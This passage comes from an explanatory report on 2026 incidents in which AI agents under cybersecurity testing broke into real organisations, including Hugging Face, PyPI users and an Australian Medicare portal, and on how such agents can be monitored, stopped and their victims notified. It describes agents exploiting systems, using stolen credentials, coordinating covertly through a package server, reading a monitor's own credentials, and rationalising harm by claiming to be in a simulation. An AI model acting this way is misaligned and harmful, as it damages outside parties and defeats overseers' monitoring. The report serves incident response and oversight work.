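Four of the six runs attacked the same company, which had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then used. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was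 real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. But the earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and the third had not yet responded. In its report, Anthropic lists real-time log monitoring among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner. Previously, it had generally run automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of test transcripts.

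The first search was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic reported that it had relied on an AI agent to decide where to look, and that the agent had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training runs and logs of sub-agents. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then read. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude was judging other Claude models, so it was less independent than an outside reviewer would be. METR has begun its own investigation.

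Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new monitors, which block an action before it runs, caught them reliably. The classifiers that screen customers' usage for cyberattacks would also have blocked all three. A third kind, which reviews each action its coding agent takes, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's.

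The monitors that read reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was inside a simulation, and the monitor classed the run as harmless on that basis. A check that relies on an agent's own account can repeat the agent's mistakes. Evidence from outside the agent, such as the list of 15 machines that had installed the package, avoids this problem.

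Anthropic at first took the models' written reasoning largely at face value, and in July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that they were in a simulation, despite strong evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based on that reasoning. Its tests of newer models in a simulated version of the incident are hard to generalise from, because those models did serious harm only after correctly concluding that they were in a simulation.

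### What deployers can run in 2026

Anthropic had its own engineers, full transcripts and a model that could read nine million of them, which is much more than a travel firm has. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, July 2026) argues that regulators and safety experts assume a monitoring infrastructure that does not yet exist in mature form. Srikumar leads AI safety work at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Nguyen is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations.

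They give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients, where keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive and the data is spread over several companies that do not share it. Even a company as large as Meta took two hours in March to stop an internal agent that was exposing sensitive user and company data. Agents are also doing more that needs monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that act on the world, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

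They recommend spending the most on monitoring where failure would do the most damage. An agent that decides on loans needs closer monitoring than one that summarises meetings. The same idea applies within a single stream of traffic. Anthropic's real-time classifiers once added 23% to the cost of running a model, and the company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and an expensive one only on what the light check flagged. The weak point of this design is the light check, because anything it lets through never reaches the expensive one.

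Some engineers would rather restrict agents than monitor them, for instance by running them in sealed environments with few permissions. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that restrictions matter but point out that they protect only against failures someone has predicted. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the main protection was a sealed environment, and a misconfiguration had removed it without anyone noticing. Still, if the booking agent had been able to use only logins the firm had issued, the firm would have had one fewer thing to detect.

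### Contracts that forbid keeping the data

Many business customers have *zero data retention* agreements, under which the developer deletes prompts and responses as soon as it has processed them. Classifiers can still check each request as it passes, but a harmful pattern may show only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. No single request would reveal this, because the evidence is the order of events.

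Anthropic first tried ending these agreements for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026 it kept customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. By default no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can read them after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Companies in regulated industries objected. Anthropic had warned that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

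A system that entered public testing on 23 November lets eligible customers keep the 30 days of records in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Metz reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the stored records from time to time. If the software finds a problem, it alerts both the customer, who decides what to do, and Anthropic, which cannot see the data behind the alert. OpenAI previewed an equivalent system in August that likewise shows the company only the category and severity of a problem.

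This arrangement keeps a record that would not exist under zero retention, but it has gaps. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that it does not automatically cover data held by some other features, including sessions of the agents that Anthropic hosts for customers. Thirty days is also short. Anthropic discovered the April incidents in July and the January one in August because it still had the test transcripts. If a customer's agent had done the same things without triggering a flag, the 30-day record held by the developer or the customer would have been gone by then.

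### Logs that may not leave the country

A *data-residency* promise is a contract term that requires a supplier to keep a customer's data in a named country or region. It may cover only storage or also processing. If the travel firm has bought a promise that covers both in the EU, reviewers in California may be unable to open a flagged session even where the law would allow it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area. A company may send it to a country whose data protection the European Commission has recognised as adequate, or under safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, or in a few exceptional cases. Giving a company in California remote access to logs in Dublin generally counts as sending them to California.

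The booking agent's trace contains the German customer's name and travel dates. It may also contain the hotel's guest records, because the agent opened them and the trace keeps the responses it received. Sending the trace to the developer for analysis could therefore expose the guests' data a second time. The hotel group faces a similar problem if it sends its server log abroad, because the log may name guests and staff, and Brazil's data protection law also restricts transfers abroad.

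Running the check where the data is stored avoids most of this. A classifier in Dublin can read the full trace and send the developer in California only a category, a time and the model version. The developer could still notice twelve similar alerts from twelve travel firms, but it would have to ask each firm for details to tell whether they had the same cause. A developer that sells its model through a cloud company may not hold the records at all. Under Anthropic's retention rules, data from customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google Cloud stays with Amazon or Google.

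### How much monitoring is justified

The argument for keeping more is strongest for affected parties such as the hotel's guests. If the travel firm and the developer keep nothing, the guests' only protection is that somebody at the hotel notices.

The argument against monitoring is that if one session in a million is harmful, almost everyone in the logs has done nothing wrong. Each false alarm may lead a reviewer to read an innocent person's session, perhaps in another country, and the single classifier in the example would produce 100,000 false alarms a day. As with agent IDs, removing names would not fully protect these people.

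The two sides want some of the same things. An independent second check would reduce the number of innocent sessions that people read from 100,000 to about 100 and let reviewers find the real cases. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a shared format for agents' logs that includes, from the start, rules on what companies record, who can see it and how long they keep it.

Leaving the logs with the customer is a harder compromise to judge. It suits a bank whose credentials someone has stolen, because the bank wants to find out what happened and has staff who can investigate. It works less well for the hotel group, because the travel firm would hold the evidence of its own agent's misconduct and might not disclose it. The developer would know that something had happened and could suspend the firm's account, but could not tell the hotel group what the agent had done.

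A firm could keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. To trace the damage, the hotel mostly needs to know which outside systems the agent contacted, when, and with which account. It does not need the customer's conversation about the holiday. The travel firm could delete the conversation after a month and keep the list of outside contacts for a year, though even the list would be sensitive for some users.

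## Raising an alert inside the company and stopping the agent

An alert about the booking agent may come from the travel firm's own software or from a receptionist phoning from Rio. Either way, someone at the firm has to decide how serious the problem is and whether to stop an agent that is serving thousands of other customers. Companies that run large online services routinely make such decisions when something breaks, and most follow a similar process.

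### Severity levels, on-call staff and one person in command

These companies grade each problem on a *severity* scale, often from SEV1 (the worst) to SEV4. The grade determines whom to wake, how fast they must respond and which managers must hear about it, so that nobody has to argue about this at night. The travel firm's scale might look like this:

| Level | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
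| SEV1 | The agent has changed or exposed data in an outsider's system | Wake the on-call engineer, put one person in command, stop the agent before investigating |
| SEV2 | The agent tried a login the firm did not issue, and the other system refused it | Wake the on-call engineer, pause the copies involved |
| SEV3 | The agent is booking the wrong dates for some customers | Tell the responsible team the same day |
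| SEV4 | The agent is slow | Put it on the list of repairs |

Many severity scales measure only harm to the company's own service, such as the share of customers who cannot use it. The damage in Brazil would rank near the bottom of such a scale, because the travel firm's website kept working and only one customer saw an error. A firm that runs agents also has to grade harm to outsiders.

Engineers take turns *on call*, often for a week at a time. Paging software phones the engineer on duty, and if nobody answers within a few minutes it phones a backup and then a manager. For a serious incident, one person becomes the *incident commander*, a role that online services borrowed from the Californian fire services of the 1970s. The commander decides what happens next, while others do the repairs, write to customers and keep a log. Without a commander, one engineer may delete a machine whose records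 another needs.

When an incident outlasts a shift, companies with offices around the world hand it to an office where it is morning. In a good handover, the outgoing commander names the new one, waits for that person to accept, and passes on a written record of what staff know, what they have tried and what they have yet to decide. The travel firm is too small to hand incidents over this way. When a receptionist in Rio phones at eight on a July evening, it is one in the morning in Amsterdam but four in the afternoon in California, where the developer's staff are still at work.

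The firm also needs to write down who may stop the agent without asking anyone. Stopping it costs money, and an engineer who must first find a director at one in the morning will be tempted to wait. The document should protect an engineer who stops the agent over a false alarm and say who may restart it, which is often a harder decision than stopping it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

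OpenAI had documented much of this before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It had described its escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations for the Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The same survey found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists ways an incident might be discovered, including staff reports and the press. It also mentions procedures for judging severity and notifying the right teams, but its section on incidents does not say who may order an agent to be stopped.

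OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, and they were not in customer use. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards, and the agents were not meant to have internet access. Most of what is known about OpenAI's decisions comes from its own technical report, published on 26 August.

During training in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using a software package server as a message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. Six weeks later, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or what it meant for agents to be communicating this way.

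On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which something was probing machines on the research network for open connections. The on-call responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other machines. Their explanation was correct, but they advised against stopping the test. They may have been reassured because the test was meant to produce attacks, which made the alert seem innocent. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before the alert, and they kept using them until 4 July.

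Late that day the server failed under the agents' traffic. This outage, rather than the agents' unauthorised behaviour, led OpenAI to open a security incident on 5 July. Responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server's software. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had reached the internet again by another route. The responders had repaired the server but had not yet understood that the agents shared ways of getting out.

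The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

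A security alert about unusual use of internal credentials, raised at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. Responders began stopping them at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. That connected the two cases, and OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

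OpenAI therefore went public about a day after making the connection, but took 22 days after the 27 June alert to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also highlights the signals in May and June. OpenAI concedes the point in two documents of the same date. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have".

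At each stage, some people at OpenAI had information that others lacked. The team that saw the message board in May could have told the responders in June that the activity had been going on for a month, and the responders could have told the leaders in July that the agents were cooperating. A written handover record is meant to pass such facts between groups.

### Which incidents OpenAI makes public

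OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (16 September) describes how the company will disclose cases where its models depart from their intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing reports. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require a wider safety review or a warning to another organisation, have no deadline. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular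 reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Incidents with an outside victim are therefore the most likely to have no publication deadline.

The main objection is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* points out that employees can ask for publication, but the company's technical staff decide. OpenAI's earlier decisions give some reason for worry. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew its agents had taken over the dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company has acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public.

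OpenAI published six cases along with the framework. In the oldest, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The public learned of it some eleven months later, though the new deadlines should prevent such delays for simple cases. OpenAI says the six reports do not indicate how often such incidents happen.

No industry-wide standard exists for disclosing such behaviour, and OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Some judgement is also reasonable, because publishing every odd output would bury the important cases. But the deadlines apply only to cases that OpenAI has already chosen to disclose. It could publish the number of cases that its staff flagged but its leaders declined to disclose, which would give outsiders some idea of how much is left out. Whether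 the law required a report about Hugging Face is a separate question.

### The 30-minute rule

Other changes that OpenAI announced in August are meant to stop the agents. The company has connected the monitors that read its models' reasoning to a paging system, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

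Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the test unless somebody finds a good reason to continue, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The rule would have required a pause by about 12:35 after the alert of 19 July, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes that OpenAI applies the rule to alerts from the tool that raised that one, which was a different security tool.

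The rule's effect depends largely on what staff count as a false positive. The responders in June correctly identified a port sweep but decided that it did not matter. If staff can close an alert as a false positive because the activity belongs to a test, the rule would have changed nothing that day. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and that list would have given the June responders less discretion.

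The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It is building tools to halt every test of a given type across the company, and wants tests to end automatically if paged staff do not respond. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned about these particular behaviours when it reviewed the incident, so the estimate is a weaker guide to how the monitors would handle a different kind of incident.

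The rule also depends on alerts being rare enough for people to take seriously. A team that must pause important work several times a week for false alarms will start closing alerts quickly or ask for a narrower definition of "severe". OpenAI has limited the forced decision to the most severe alerts, so false alarms disrupt less work, but grading alerts correctly becomes more important.

### Anthropic blocks first and calls a human afterwards

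Anthropic published changes to its safety measures on 31 August, after its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It now runs classifiers that look in real time for attempts to escape a test environment or reach the internet. When a classifier finds one, the system blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the test and notifies a person, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026).

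OpenAI's procedure for severe alerts lets the agent keep running for up to 30 minutes after the page while a person decides what to do. Anthropic's stops the agent first, so a slow response doesn't give it more time to do harm. But it stops the agent only when the classifier detects a problem. A person reading an alert can notice something that nobody trained a classifier to find, as OpenAI's responders eventually did on 20 July.

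Ending a test by mistake does little harm because staff can run it again, but ending a customer's task is more awkward because the booking agent might already have reserved the room without paying for it. The developer in the earlier invented example, whose classifier raised 100,000 false alerts a day, would cut off that many harmless sessions. A rule that works in a laboratory might therefore need a second check before it is used on customers' agents.

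Anthropic also paused its cybersecurity tests in July, then resumed them with new conditions for outside testing companies. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that testers must keep the model in a sealed environment without internet access and monitor it continuously. The tester may be in another country and may be the only one watching, so a testing contract should say whether the tester can stop a run on its own authority and how soon it must call the developer.

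Besides rules like these, Anthropic publishes a compliance framework for SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. The framework covers the company's response to safety incidents.

### Stopping an agent that runs in several regions

Suppose the travel firm has grown and now runs copies of the booking agent in Dublin, Frankfurt and Singapore. An engineer who ends the program in Dublin has stopped a third of it, perhaps for a few seconds, because cloud software often restarts programs that end unexpectedly. A full stop takes several steps:

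1. Block new copies from starting in any region.
2. Withdraw the agent's permissions, including its logins, payment accounts and access to the model.
3. Cut its outgoing network connections.
4. Save its logs and memory, then end the running copies.
5. Look for what it left behind, such as sub-agents, scheduled jobs or new accounts.

Stopping the agent can take the longest, even inside a single company that controls its own research systems. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used as message boards. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down everything that ran on the family of models mainly responsible. It then found another version with little traffic, which it shut down on 29 July.

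In the booking example, several companies can each stop part of the agent's work:

| Who | What they can cut off | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel firm (Netherlands) | Its own copies, logins and payment accounts | Copies and sub-agents missing from its inventory |
| Developer (California) | The model, for all the firm's copies at once | Programs the agent has already started, or the whole agent if it can switch to another company's model |
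| Cloud host (Ireland) | The machines it rents out | Copies on other companies' machines |
| Hotel group (Brazil) | The maintenance login and traffic from the agent's addresses | The agent's work at every other hotel |

The developer can stop the agent fastest, since an agent normally calls the model at every step. But suspending the travel firm's account would also stop every other service the firm has built on the model. The developer would want good evidence first, and at one in the morning in Amsterdam there may be nobody at the firm to ask.

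### Leases: permission that runs out

Every step so far requires an order to arrive. If the connection between Dublin and Singapore fails just as the engineer sends it, the Singapore copies keep running. A *lease*, a permission that expires unless somebody renews it, avoids this problem. Engineers have used leases since the 1980s to coordinate computers that may lose contact with one another.

The travel firm's agent software would request permission from a lease server every five minutes and receive a signed token that expires after ten minutes. Before each action, the tool the agent is about to use, such as the payment system, would check the signature and compare the expiry time with its own clock. To stop the agent, an engineer would tell the lease server to refuse further requests, without having to reach Singapore.

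After an engineer cuts off the agent, it can keep its access for at most the length of the lease plus the largest difference between the clocks. In the worst case, the agent renews its lease an instant before the cutoff, so its token has the full ten minutes left. If the payment system's clock is 30 seconds slow, that system accepts the token for another 30 seconds, for a total of 10.5 minutes. If the firm instead issued a 24-hour credential at 09:00 and cut off the agent at 09:05, the credential would still work until 09:00 the next morning, unless each tool also checked a list of cancelled credentials.

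The 10.5-minute limit holds only under certain conditions:

- **Every tool must check.** The Brazilian database knows nothing about the firm's leases and would accept the maintenance password at any time. To cover such cases, the firm would have to send all the agent's outgoing traffic through a gateway that checks the lease.
- **The agent must not be able to issue its own permission.** During the OpenAI incident, agents obtained access tokens from the rebuilt package server that were valid for a year.
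- **Tools must check again during long jobs.** A large file transfer that starts in the tenth minute could otherwise run for an hour.
- **Only one authority may renew.** If Singapore has its own lease server and loses contact with Dublin, it may go on renewing leases that Dublin has ended.

Leases therefore work best inside systems the firm controls. The owner of another system can still cut off the agent by changing the password, if the owner knows about the agent.

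### The cost of short leases

A healthy agent also loses its access if a network failure keeps it from renewing. Shorter leases stop a harmful agent sooner but make such interruptions more common. The following figures assume that agents renew halfway through each lease and that clocks differ by at most 30 seconds:

| Lease | Longest access after cut-off | Shortest network failure that can stop a healthy agent | Renewals per agent per day |
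| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | Almost none | 2,880 |
| 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 288 |
| 1 hour | 60.5 minutes | 29.5 minutes | 48 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours and 30 seconds | Just under 12 hours | 2 |

The third column shows the worst case, in which the failure begins just before a renewal and the tool's clock is 30 seconds fast. The one-minute lease is unusable with clocks this far apart, because the tool could reject a token just as the agent was due to renew it. Most servers keep much better time than that, so a firm that monitored its clocks could use shorter leases.

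A failure of the lease server would be worse than a broken link to one region, because every copy in the world would lose access within ten minutes, including copies that had reserved a room and were about to pay. Once the server recovered, a badly written agent might start over and book the room twice. The agent should record each completed step outside its own memory and check that record before repeating anything.

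The firm can set different time limits for different tasks. It could give the agent an hour for comparing prices, where a mistake does little harm, and five minutes for payments and for changing data in other companies' systems. During a network failure, customers could still search but not book.

Even a short lease leaves time for damage. On 11 July, an OpenAI agent uploaded a specially made file to Hugging Face, and three minutes later Hugging Face's servers returned internal configuration data. Refusing to renew a ten-minute lease from the moment of the upload might not have prevented that. Of these methods, only blocking an action before it runs, as Anthropic now does in its tests, could have prevented it, and only if the classifier had recognised the file as an attack.

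Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. After the booking agent's last lease runs out, the reservations table is still overwritten and the file of guest records is still open to anyone on the internet. The travel firm cannot close that file without using a login it has no right to use. The hotel group can close it and restore the table from a backup, but only after it finds out what happened.

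## Warning an affected organisation in another country

The travel firm has to reach someone at the hotel group in Brazil who can take down the open file of guest records, and convince them the warning is real. The group could remove the file within minutes if it knew about it, but nobody at the travel firm has ever spoken to the hotel group's technical staff. If an engineer rings the front desk in Rio and starts talking about passwords, the receptionist may well suspect fraud.

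### Finding the right person

Security researchers have to work out whom to contact whenever they find a flaw in a stranger's system. The quickest place to look is *security.txt*, a text file that an organisation can publish at a fixed location on its website. The IETF published the format in 2022. The file must contain at least one contact, such as an email address or phone number, and an expiry date, after which the details may be out of date. It can also give an encryption key and the languages the staff read. Software can fetch these files, so a developer whose agents had broken into a hundred organisations could collect the published contacts in minutes. But publishing the file is voluntary, and an organisation with weak security, such as a hotel group that left a maintenance login on a public page, may well not have one.

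Without that file, the firm can try the mailboxes that many organisations keep by convention, such as "security" or "abuse" at their domain name. It can also look up the damaged server's internet address with the regional registry, which records who holds each block of addresses and publishes a contact for complaints. The contact often belongs to a hosting company, which knows how to reach its customer.

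A firm that gets no answer can turn to a national *computer emergency response team* (CERT), which receives reports of security incidents and passes them to the organisations concerned. Most countries have a national team, and hundreds of teams belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which publishes a directory of its members. The travel firm can write to CERT.br, the Brazilian team, or ask the Dutch national team to do so. CERT.br's staff can ring the hotel group in Portuguese, and the hotel group can check who they are.

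A national team usually cannot order the victim to do anything, and it may deal with a power company's problem before a hotel's. Some firms will also hesitate to tell an official body that their own agent broke into something. Australia's national cyber security centre, for example, is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency. The travel firm should still write to the hotel group and CERT.br at the same time, because either message may go unread and sending both takes little extra effort.

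### Reporting a flaw and reporting a break-in

Most of these channels developed around *coordinated disclosure*, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the organisation that can fix it, keeps quiet while it does so (90 days is a common limit) and then publishes. OpenAI used this route on 6 July, when it told JFrog about the flaw its agents had exploited in JFrog's package server.

Keeping quiet about a flaw makes sense while it is still secret and its owner is repairing it. After a break-in, the victim has to change passwords, save its logs before they expire and perhaps warn its own customers, and every day's delay in telling the victim makes this harder. Staff who receive a report of a flaw usually begin by testing whether it exists, but staff who receive a report of a break-in should begin by finding out what the intruder did. A developer whose agent has used a flaw to get into a system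 should therefore report both, starting with the break-in.

The sender can also limit who sees a warning by marking it under the *Traffic Light Protocol*, which security teams use and FIRST maintains. Red means that only the named recipients may see the message. Amber lets them share it on a need-to-know basis within their organisation and with its clients, and a stricter version leaves out the clients. Green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear sets no limit.

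If the travel firm marked its warning amber, the hotel group would need permission to show it to the company that maintains its reservation software, because amber allows sharing with clients but not suppliers. The labels are a convention and do not override a legal duty to tell a regulator or the guests. A firm whose own agent caused the harm has an interest in choosing a restrictive label, so the hotel group should feel free to question it.

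### What a useful first notice contains

The travel firm's first message to the hotel group might read like this, in Portuguese as well as English:

> **Urgent: our AI agent broke into your reservations database, and guest records are public.** Between 09:06 and 09:11 Brasília time today, an AI agent that our company runs logged in to your database with a maintenance account. Nobody authorised this. The agent overwrote part of the reservations table and left a file of guest records publicly accessible at the web address below. Please take the file down first, then change the maintenance password and save today's server logs. We stopped the agent at 20:20 Brasília time. Its requests came from the two internet addresses below, and some include a trace number beginning 7c1e. We do not know whether anyone has downloaded the file or whether the agent read other tables. You can reach our incident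 commander at any hour on the number below, which is also on our website. CERT.br has a copy of this message. We will write again by noon tomorrow, your time, even if we have learned nothing new.

The notice does not explain why the agent did it, because the travel firm may need weeks to find out and the hotel group can close the file without knowing. It separates what the firm knows from what it doesn't, so that the hotel group won't mistake an unanswered question for good news. Criminals also send urgent messages about passwords, so the hotel group can confirm that the notice is genuine by checking its phone number against the firm's website or asking CERT.br. The notice names no guests, since several people may read a shared inbox.

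### The Medicare statistics portal, June to September 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The model had to answer research questions using published information. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports, from the company's statement, that one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

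The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures from the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs Medicare payments, operates the site. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California, the agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It used this access to read internal files and write a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records, and ministers later called the impact minor.

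Nobody in Australia noticed the break-in. OpenAI found it around 11 August, during a review of billions of past runs that it had begun after the Hugging Face incident. The events that followed are unusually well documented because Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the correspondence in order.

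OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, which was 9:42 a.m. on Wednesday in San Francisco. It went to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws, and OpenAI described its subject as a "security vulnerability". The company explained how the agent had got in and what it had read, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Staff found the email at 2:12 on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, in what the agency calls a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking whether the flaw was real after the weekend and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September, when Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not learn of it until nine days after the email arrived. According to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian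 health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Before that, government staff had exchanged worried messages about whether OpenAI would announce it first.

The notice was also partly wrong. OpenAI had written that its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. Gibson reports that the company's 28 September statement listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. The early account of the agents' contact with other government sites changed too. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing their contact with three other sites as apparently "entirely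 normal". Four days later OpenAI disclosed that a New South Wales crime statistics site had returned configuration data and logs, and that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. OpenAI itself is unsure whether the agents should have been able to see the Victorian data.

### Where the 98 days went

The public learned of the break-in 98 days after it happened. The delay has three parts:

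| Stage | Dates | Days | Who could have shortened it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the break-in to its discovery | 18 June to about 11 August | 54 | OpenAI, by monitoring its tests as they ran; Services Australia, by monitoring its server |
| From discovery to the first notice | About 11 August to 10 September | 30 | OpenAI |
| From the first notice to the public announcement | 10 to 24 September | 14 | Mostly the Australian government; OpenAI, by contacting more senior people |

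OpenAI had the record of the run from the first day, so a monitor looking for commands sent to outside servers might have raised an alert within minutes. Services Australia could also have detected the breach, since an outsider was running commands on its machine. At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government also wanted to know why its own systems had missed it.

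For a month, only OpenAI knew about the incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected. Some checking was reasonable, because a developer reviewing billions of runs will find many that look alarming but involve only public data, and agencies would learn to ignore warnings if too many were mistaken. But after a month of checking, OpenAI's notice was still wrong about credentials. Meanwhile, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it, and Services Australia's testers confirmed on 15 September that it still existed.

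OpenAI could also have reached the government faster once it decided to. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. Even if Altman did not yet know about the breach, the company had better contacts in Canberra than a public inbox. It could also have sent a copy to the cyber security centre, an obvious recipient.

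Services Australia lost a day and a half because nobody opened OpenAI's email, and then lost a weekend. An automatic alert for messages about break-ins, or a phone call from OpenAI when no reply came, would have saved most of that time. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said attackers used to take roughly two and a half years to exploit a newly found flaw and, with AI, now take some 10 hours. By that measure, checking an inbox once a day is too slow, even when staff do it as planned.

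According to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*, a 2024 audit had already found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The later part of the delay is easier to defend, because officials needed to secure the site and find out what had happened before they told the public. Gallagher said the agency had closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

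### OpenAI's apology

OpenAI apologised on 28 September. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed the sites without authority and that it should have handled its response better. Kwon repeated the apology in person a week later and told the inquiry it is better to inform people even with partial information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI now promises to notify those affected immediately and update them regularly. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

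Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on that review and using its own models to read about 50 petabytes of data. By October the company had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. At that scale, staff cannot search for each victim's contact details by hand, so a developer would do well to agree in advance with national teams on how to send them notices in bulk.

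### How other victims heard

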